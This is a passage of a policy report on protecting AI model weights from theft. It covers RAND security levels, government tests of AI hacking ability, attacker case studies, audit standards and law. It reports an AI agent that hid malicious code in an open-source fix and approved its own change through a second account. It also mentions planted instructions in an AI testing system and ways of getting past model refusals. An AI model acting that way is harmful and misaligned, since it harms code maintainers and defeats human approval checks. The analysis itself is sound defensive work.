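SL3 and SL4 differ partly in business priorities. At SL3, a company can still operate fairly normally. At SL4, RAND would have it put leak prevention ahead of its other goals and occasionally test its employees' integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar view about research secrets. They judged that a company could protect these secrets at level 3 within "recognizable corporate structures", but that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how it operates.

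RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls designed for developers to implement in six to 12 months. How long a company needs will depend on where it starts. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* (2025) that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no public source confirmed it.

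The task force has a longer timetable for stopping states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised hardware and staff vetting. The task force wants developers who have made these preparations to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

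Under the draft, such a company would operate very differently from an ordinary technology firm. Its network would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in smaller isolated areas, or enclaves, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave, so a thief who got past the other defences still could not take the whole file quickly. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. The rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allowed, no windows. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

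Some of the necessary equipment may not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If no one can secure those links, training one model across several sites might become impractical.

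In her talk, Thiergart had questioned whether a developer could keep running models for customers at SL5 at all. She also thought that American security clearances were too slow for the industry, and that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed government-owned data centres run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

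The two timetables are not strictly comparable because one covers adopting a list of controls and the other covers developing options that a company might never use. RAND's six to 12 months is also a design aim, and a developer could adopt every control but run some of them badly. Even so, a company can now buy or build most of what it needs to defend against criminals, while money alone would not be enough against the most capable states because some of the necessary technology and legal authority is missing.

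### Why claims about criminals are easier to verify

RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor who declared a company safe from the most capable states would have to side with some of these experts against others.

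The agreement about criminals was strongest for digital attacks, such as exploiting software or stealing passwords. Opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and the recruitment or coercion of staff, and these areas include several of the methods for which OC3 scores a 4. Some experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered so large a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Restricting access is central to SL3, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a company with 200 authorised people had met it.

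Testers can also imitate criminals more realistically than they can imitate states. Attackers regularly use Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits made for legitimate penetration testing, and researchers publish many of the flaws that criminals exploit. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the OC3 budget of $1 million to have ten professionals try to steal its weights, but it could not realistically stage an operation on the OC5 scale.

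Only a state could probably give a realistic imitation of a state attack. Nevo recommended quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, because commercial testers cannot reproduce some advanced state techniques. If an ordinary security firm tries to break in and fails, the developer therefore learns something useful about how well it can resist criminals, but much less about how well it can resist foreign intelligence services.

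An assessor testing a claim of security against criminals can describe the attacker, copy much of its behaviour and explain the result to other experts who broadly agree with that description. The claim is still not easy to verify, because a gang may be more inventive than the testers, and experts who agree about a threat can all be wrong.

### Many weak attempts

Weak attackers can together pose a serious risk if enough of them try. In the earlier example, ten groups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, which gave a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one would succeed. With twenty such groups, also an illustrative number, that chance rises to about 64 per cent. The developer would then be as likely to lose its weights as if it faced a single state operation with the same chance of success.

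The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because all twenty groups face the same defences and their chances probably rise and fall together. In an extreme case, the only way in would be through a mistake that any competent gang would find. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the developer had made that mistake, each group would have a 5 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeded would also be 5 per cent, however many tried.

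The real figure probably lies between 5 and 64 per cent. It will be nearer 64 if the groups use different methods or if the company often changes its systems and introduces new mistakes, and nearer 5 if the company learns from each failed attempt. An assessor who reports a combined risk should state how many attempts it covers and how closely they are related, because those two assumptions may affect the result more than anything the testers found.

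Strong defences against ordinary criminal methods are especially valuable because one fix can stop many attackers. But withstanding dozens of amateurs is poor evidence that a developer could withstand an organised gang. RAND's list of serious breaches includes the hacking group Lapsus$'s theft of source code from Microsoft in 2022. Microsoft had invested heavily in security, and Lapsus$ was far less capable than a leading state.

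### When criminals and states overlap

The distinction between criminal and state attackers is less clear in practice, because some criminal groups work with governments. A state might pay a gang, protect it from prosecution or give it a zero-day. With that help, the same gang could run an operation that exceeds OC3. RAND's scale can account for this because it ranks operations by their resources.

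After a theft, a developer could argue that the gang had state backing and so fell outside its security claim, and outsiders would often struggle to prove otherwise. The assessor and the developer should therefore define the excluded attackers by what they can do. A tester can imitate "a group with access to several zero-days", but establishing that a group has "links to a foreign government" requires intelligence that both parties may lack.

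Stolen material can also move between criminals and states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who cannot use a research secret might sell it to someone with more resources. The same could happen with model weights, so a criminal group might attack a developer planning to sell the weights, even if it has not yet found a buyer.

Models passing from states to criminals are a bigger problem for claims about security against criminals than models passing the other way. Stein-Perlman warned that a state could steal a model and then sell it, publish it or fail to protect it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, anyone who obtains the weights could redistribute an unrestricted version widely.

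A state that stole a model would have good reasons not to share it, since sharing would give away an advantage and might reveal the theft. But intelligence agencies also suffer leaks. Among its examples of severe breaches, RAND cites 2017 press reports about leaked National Security Agency secrets and a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained.

The effect on the overall risk can be large. Suppose, again only for illustration, that in a given year criminals have a 2 per cent chance of stealing a model directly, some state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing it, and a state's copy has a 20 per cent chance of eventually reaching criminals. The indirect route then carries a 6 per cent risk, three times the direct one, and if the two are independent the combined risk is about 8 per cent. Halving the direct risk would reduce the total only to about 7 per cent.

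Direct theft would matter more if leakage were less likely, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of leakage. A developer could still state the chance it assumes. If it releases a dangerous model partly because criminals are unlikely to obtain the weights, its estimate has to include the chance that they get them from somebody else.

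## How AI tools strengthen criminals and amateurs

In 2024, RAND described a criminal group with ten professionals, several months and $1 million. AI models can now do much of the technical work of a break-in, so a defence that could stop such a group in 2024 may not stop it today. Researchers have measured the models' hacking skills in some detail, but they have much less evidence on how far those skills would help someone steal model weights.

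### How long a task a model can complete

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks their hacking ability with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it is expected to complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

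In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, partly because it had run out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

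These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time, so they understate what an attacker could achieve by paying for more. The trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. But the tasks test individual skills, which a thief would have to combine.

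### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests the combination on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The network was an easy target because AISI had planted the weaknesses, nobody defended the machines, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

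AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a much harder network, a simulated research company with strong security controls and no planted attack route. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

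The models started with a connection to the network but no password. They had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's administrator, which would give them control of the domain's Windows systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

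Cost matters especially for claims about amateurs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's amateur has several days and up to $1,000, enough for five such runs, and the criminal group's $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000. However, paying for the runs would not be enough to get this result, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards off.

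The test also favoured the attacker in other ways. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the software lacked recent updates. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

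Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14 per cent, and 39 per cent on the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. That same month, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with access to the live internet. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models took unprompted action against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. The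 agent had picked the wrong project, but its method matters for weight security because a rule requiring two people to approve an action fails if one attacker controls both accounts.

### When criminals get the same abilities

AISI's most impressive results come from closed models, whose developers can refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. These controls don't work on an open-weight model, because a criminal can download it, run it on private machines and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

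AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how long criminals have to wait for an open model to match a closed one. It pairs open and closed models of similar ability and compares their release dates. On 70 separate hacking tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the range "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it has only a few ranges.

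The open models were also cheaper. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, however, and it sometimes refused a task, which AISI got around by asking again.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open model should match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Haigh also expects open models to reach this level during 2027. It could take longer, because AISI's estimate does not show that open models will repeat the large jumps of spring 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well below the best closed models in July. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 nevertheless beat GLM-5.2 and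 that its safeguards did not block offensive work.

Criminals can sometimes use closed models too, so an assessor should not assume that they have only open ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. This calculation only illustrates why a high refusal rate doesn't rule out misuse, since real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

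### What attackers have done with AI

Developers' threat reports describe how attackers use AI in practice. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic had investigated was using AI this way, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The cases below come from that report, which labels each group with a "GTG" number.

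| Group | State link | What AI added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, with at least one Russian-speaking operator | Russian espionage, by Anthropic's attribution | Checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking | Espionage; collected material that matched state priorities | Searched for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock | Found several unknown flaws in a major security product; targeted about 50 organisations |
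| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | None given; extortion | Searched 1.8 million Android apps for leaked passwords and keys, and did much of the work inside victims' systems | Took data on about 200 client organisations from one software company |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking | None given; financial motive | Adapted one successful method to many similar targets | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
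| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | None given; political motive | Helped develop an attack on an undocumented WordPress flaw and write custom tools | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-10007's link to a state is less certain than GTG-20006's. Anthropic identified two of GTG-10007's operators as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and named no agency that directed them. The group's workflow, mentioned earlier, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If students can do this without a government's help, RAND's low score for criminals' access to zero-days at scale is probably out of date. But the possible zero-days still need checking, and the group may have had help that Anthropic did not see.

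The criminal cases show gains mainly in speed and number of victims. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The group most relevant to AI developers is GTG-50020, because it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the system's keys to several companies' models. It then tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, all of which failed. Anthropic reported that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. This is modest evidence in favour of Anthropic's defences, but the group was seeking access to the model, not a copy of its weights.

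Anthropic's conclusion that intent now separates criminals from states more than sophistication does is too strong for weight theft. The attacks it described relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems, and people still chose the targets. None of the criminal cases involved anything like the wiretaps or planted employees that make states so hard to stop. The report also does not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can observe only the use of its own models.

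### What still limits a thief

AISI's ranges lacked the security team that a real developer has. According to Diario TI, Haigh said the newest models might well be able to break into some British organisations unaided. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time. If an intruder can take control in three hours, a team that reviews alerts the next morning will be too late. An assessor therefore needs to know both whether a developer receives alerts and how quickly it responds.

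Defenders can use the same models. The NCSC's Project DROMOS, described in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, uses frontier AI to look for flaws in government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential ones. An AI developer is better placed than most organisations because it can search its own systems with a new model months before criminals have anything similar, but it may not do so fast enough. Nevo argues that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate their introduction.

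Ordinary precautions still matter. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. The NCSC thinks AI is more likely to improve and spread existing techniques than to find entirely new flaws, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. AISI's results with the two Astra models and the work of GTG-10007 make that forecast look cautious, but a developer that neglects passwords and updates will be an easy target either way.

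According to Epoch AI, sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and that its release brought no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to read too much into benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about a future open model, because OpenAI could monitor and restrict how people used GPT-5.5.

Someone stealing model weights also has to stay inside the developer's systems long enough to remove a very large file. Size alone offers little protection, as ShinyHunters affiliates showed when they took more than a terabyte from one technology company. If a developer limits all outgoing data from its weight servers to one megabyte per second, removing one terabyte would take more than 11 days, however capable the attacker's AI is. But the limit works only if the developer enforces it on every route, and an AI agent can search continuously for exceptions.

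### Stating the attacker's AI tools

Any description of an imitated attacker should say which AI tools the attacker has. Without that, "a criminal group with $1 million" could mean the group RAND described in 2024 or one that can run thousands of automated attacks. The description should name the model, say whether its safeguards are on, and give the number of tokens the testers may use. A small allowance can make a strong model look weak. One version would read:

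> The attackers are ten experienced professionals with $1 million and no existing access. They use the most capable open-weight model available in June 2027, with its refusals removed. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, paid for from the $1 million.

A test in January 2027 cannot use the June model, which will not exist yet. The testers can instead use the best closed model available in January, with its safeguards off. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so this is a reasonable guess at what criminals will have by summer. If open models progress more slowly, the test will have been stricter than necessary. The developer can supply its own model for the test. The assessor should date the list of tools, because the older the list, the sooner the verdict goes out of date.

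RAND's 2024 scores are still a good starting point because they cover each attack vector separately. An assessor can raise the criminal scores for software flaws and stolen passwords, where AI clearly helps, and leave the score for an armed break-in unchanged, but should give a reason for each change. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A developer that still relies on the original scores should therefore have to explain why they hold for its systems.

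## Choosing the standard to test against

Once the assessor and the developer have agreed on a description of the thief, they need a standard to test the defences against. The choice can decide the result, because the same company might pass an ISO 27001 audit, fall slightly short of RAND's SL3 and badly fail the draft SL5 standard.

The standard has to match the claim, and SL3 best fits a claim about non-state attackers. SL2 would be too easy. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft to address attacks by the most capable states, so failing it is weak evidence against a company's narrower claim that it can stop criminals. RAND has described SL3 twice, loosely in 2024 and in detail in 2026.

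### RAND's 262 controls

RAND's August 2026 framework for SL3 lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the catalogue, mainly for federal agencies. Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, so the new framework is easier to adopt and check.

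NIST also publishes shorter selections from the catalogue, called baselines. The high baseline, for systems whose failure would do severe damage, contains 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing. RAND's list is shorter but not necessarily weaker. The high baseline includes emergency power and alternative sites, which keep a service running but do little to prevent theft. It also omits some optional controls that matter greatly for protecting weights, such as requiring two people to authorise an action and testing whether data can be smuggled out.

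The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 report had 38 vectors and gave criminal syndicates and insiders the lowest score on nine of them. Removing those nine would leave 29, so the new list is not just the old one without the state techniques. An assessor who used the 2024 scores to describe the attacker should compare the two lists vector by vector to find any method the attacker would use that the controls don't address.

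RAND designed the framework for gradual adoption over six to 12 months. A developer that started on the day of publication, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027. An assessor who arrives earlier will find some controls missing. The number of controls completed is a poor measure of progress, because a company could introduce 100 policies and access rules in three months and still have no limit on outgoing data.

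### From an attack vector to its controls

To use a list like this, the assessor has to know which controls are supposed to stop which attack. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a more general guide from RAND, maps controls to threats in this way. It matches one control, encrypting model weights and restricting access to authorised staff, to four threats, including model theft, supply-chain attacks and model extraction. But encrypting a stored file does little to stop model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs the model from its answers, so an assessor can use the mapping to identify relevant controls but not to prove that they are sufficient.

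One of the vectors in Nevo's list is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights to a spare server to investigate a fault and forgets to delete them. A gang with a stolen password for that server could take the weights without touching the main storage system. As an illustration, the table traces this vector through NIST's catalogue, though RAND's own selection of controls may differ.

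| NIST control | What it does in this case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| CM-12, information location | The company records every place that holds the weights and who can reach it | Nobody records a copy made in a hurry |
| AC-6, least privilege | Staff get only the access their jobs require, so fewer passwords open the server | People keep their access after changing teams |
| SC-28, protection of information at rest | The company encrypts the copy | The key is on the same server |
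| AC-2(12), account monitoring for atypical usage | Security staff receive an alert when an account starts reading terabytes | Nobody reads the alert until morning |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement, with AC-4(4) for encrypted data | The network blocks transfers to unapproved destinations, even if the thief has encrypted the file | One route out has no block |

A developer adopting the controls gradually should start by finding every copy of its weights, because it cannot encrypt or monitor a copy it does not know about. The controls also depend on one another. If the gang's stolen account can decrypt the file, monitoring and the limits on outgoing data have to stop the theft. Most of these controls also protect against other vectors, so running one badly can weaken several defences at once.

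Many NIST controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-2(13), for example, requires an organisation to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk, within a period it chooses. One developer might choose an hour and another seven days, and both could pass. If outgoing data is limited to one megabyte per second, an angry employee could remove about 0.6 terabytes in seven days. Unless the standard sets these values, the assessor should report them as well as the pass.

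The 2024 benchmark is much looser. For example, RAND recommended giving far fewer people access to the weights, which leaves the assessor to decide how many people are few enough. The 2026 framework divides the work into smaller controls that an assessor can check one by one, so two assessors are more likely to agree. But the older version's requirements for two independent layers of security and an elite outside red team direct attention to how the defences work together, so an assessor who uses the 262 controls should keep both.

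The newer framework also has almost no track record. RAND published it before AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network. A pass in 2027 would show that a developer had adopted the measures RAND's researchers thought necessary in mid-2026. The assessor would still have to consider whether advances in criminals' tools had made those measures inadequate.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and CMMC

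Developers more often advertise general security certificates, which business customers ask for. These certificates show that a company manages its security systematically, but the company has a large say in which systems the auditor examines.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management describes the system that the auditor will examine and chooses whether to add subjects such as confidentiality to the basic security criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

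For a Type 2 report, the auditor usually tests a sample. Suppose a company granted access to a system 400 times in a year and skipped the required approval in 20 cases. An auditor who checked 25 grants at random would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding none of the 20. Sampling is a reasonable way to establish whether a company generally follows its procedures, but it is less suited to assessing protection against theft, because a thief may need only one unapproved account.

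ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company sets the boundary of its management system, assesses its own risks and explains which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex apply. An outside certification body then checks the system, makes shorter visits each year and repeats the full audit every three years. The certificate confirms that the company identifies and treats its risks systematically, but the certification body does not test the company's security by attempting a theft.

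The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for its contractors. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which either the contractor or an outside assessor checks, depending on the contract. Training slides by the defence research agency DARPA (2026) explain that these requirements protect the government's "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive material that is not secret. They are only a subset of the controls needed to keep that material confidential. Because the scope follows the government's information, it would normally exclude weights that a developer trained for its own business. A developer could put its defence documents on a small separate network, earn a valid certificate for that network and keep the weights on a cluster that the assessment doesn't cover.

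By 2025, OpenAI was advertising a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic advertised one too, alongside its ISO 27001 certificate, and Google had both for its cloud services. These matter to customers who send confidential documents to the products, but they may not cover research clusters, backups or partners' machines. The assessor should check what is covered in the system description or scope statement before relying on them.

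| Standard | Who sets the scope | What a pass shows about non-state theft |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 benchmark, 2024 | The assessor and developer, by agreement | The assessor judged the defences suitable against criminal syndicates and insiders |
| RAND's SL3 framework, 2026 | The assessor and developer, starting from RAND's 31 vectors | The developer has the specific measures RAND chose against those attackers |
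| SOC 2 Type 2 | The company's management | The chosen controls generally worked on the chosen system during the period |
| ISO 27001 | The company | The company manages security risks systematically inside the boundary it set |
| CMMC Level 2 | The location of the government's information | Little, unless the weights are on the assessed systems |

These audits can still save an assessor work. For unreleased weights, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent, such as SP 800-172 or the high baseline of SP 800-53. It also points to published tables that match the controls in SP 800-53 with those in SP 800-171 and ISO 27001. If an ISO auditor has already tested a control on the servers that hold the weights, and not just on the office network, the SL3 assessor can reuse the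 evidence.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to defend its weights, publish information about its defences, or let an outsider check them. Most recent American laws and bills focus on publication and outside checks, while the European Union also requires developers to defend their weights.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that providers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law does not specify what counts as adequate. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice, gives more detail. Developers that sign it must set a security goal naming the attackers they intend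 to stop, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

The code does not require developers to meet a RAND level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how a company could use one in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template requires a developer to meet RAND's SL3 goal before it develops a model that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of that length or longer, so a developer following the template would probably need SL3 already. METR cautions that the code does not prescribe the template's risk tiers and that the safeguards matched to them may not be sufficient.

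The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. This exemption is sensible when the downloadable model is better at everything, because a thief would gain little. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at biology, so an assessor should ask how the developer compared the two.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Developers do not have to follow it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show compliance with the AI Act by other suitable methods. Refusing to sign is therefore not evidence of weak security, but the developer still has to explain how it complies with the law.

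The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first requests for information that month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving AI models.

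The Commission may have sent its security questions to fewer companies than its copyright questions. According to Nemko Digital, which relies on Euractiv's reporting, the security questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models, while separate copyright questions went to more than 30 firms. The Commission asked the developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they protect their buildings and equipment, and what access they give outside evaluators. It did not name the developers, and it left out some others because it had already been in close contact with them, so a company that received no request has not necessarily passed a review. The answers could be valuable to an assessor, but the Commission's request is not a finding about any developer's security.

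American rules vary by state. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. A developer with mediocre defences could comply by describing them accurately. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

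| Law or bill | Main kind of duty | What it means for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the voluntary code | Defence, backed by official checks | Adequate cybersecurity; signatories must plan for outside non-state attackers and insiders |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | The developer publishes its approach to protecting unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety protocols and reports safety incidents within 72 hours |
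| Illinois SB 315 | Outside check | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Voluntary outside check | State-approved private bodies would certify developers, which would gain some protection in lawsuits |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Rules for those who check | AI auditors would have to register with the state and follow rules of conduct |

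Anyone relying on the two California bills should first confirm their current text and status. Audits under Illinois' SB 315 could produce the most useful evidence, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own published framework will learn much less than one who looks for forgotten copies of the weights.

The federal government has concentrated on what models can do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the review framework secret. Such a review could show that a model would be dangerous if stolen without establishing how easily someone could steal it. De Mooy also describes a bill, the Great American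 Artificial Intelligence Act, that would add independent audits and security testing.

Anthropic's (2026) proposal for legislation would go further than SB 53. Developers would have to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats", test it regularly by attacking it, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the proposal does not exclude insiders with access to the weights. However, its independent evaluators would mainly review the developer's risk reports and models. The developer would arrange the break-in tests itself, at least until government agencies were ready to run or share them.

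### Control lists and outcome goals

Most of the relevant standards are either lists of controls, such as RAND's list of 262, or goals for the result, such as "adequate cybersecurity" and "highly protected." RAND's 2024 report included both kinds and cautioned that meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

With a list of controls, the developer knows what to build, the assessor knows what to check, and readers can compare two companies. But a list goes out of date, and it can reward the wrong work. A developer that runs 257 of 262 controls has completed 98 per cent of the list, but a gang could still steal the weights if the missing five are the ones that would have protected a forgotten copy.

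An outcome goal avoids this because it concerns the theft itself, and it leaves the developer free to use better methods as they appear. Its weakness is vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of controls that would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors. The evaluation gave the developer zero for measurable security thresholds because the phrase doesn't specify how difficult theft must be. A developer can nearly always claim to have met a goal set in such terms.

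Other dangerous industries have faced the same choice. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American regimes that enforce security standards in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs four things: a capable organisation to lead it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The choice between a list and a goal affects only the requirements, so even an excellent list will achieve little if nobody checks compliance or acts on failures. The finding concerns whether companies adopted security measures, which is easier to observe than how many attacks those measures stopped.

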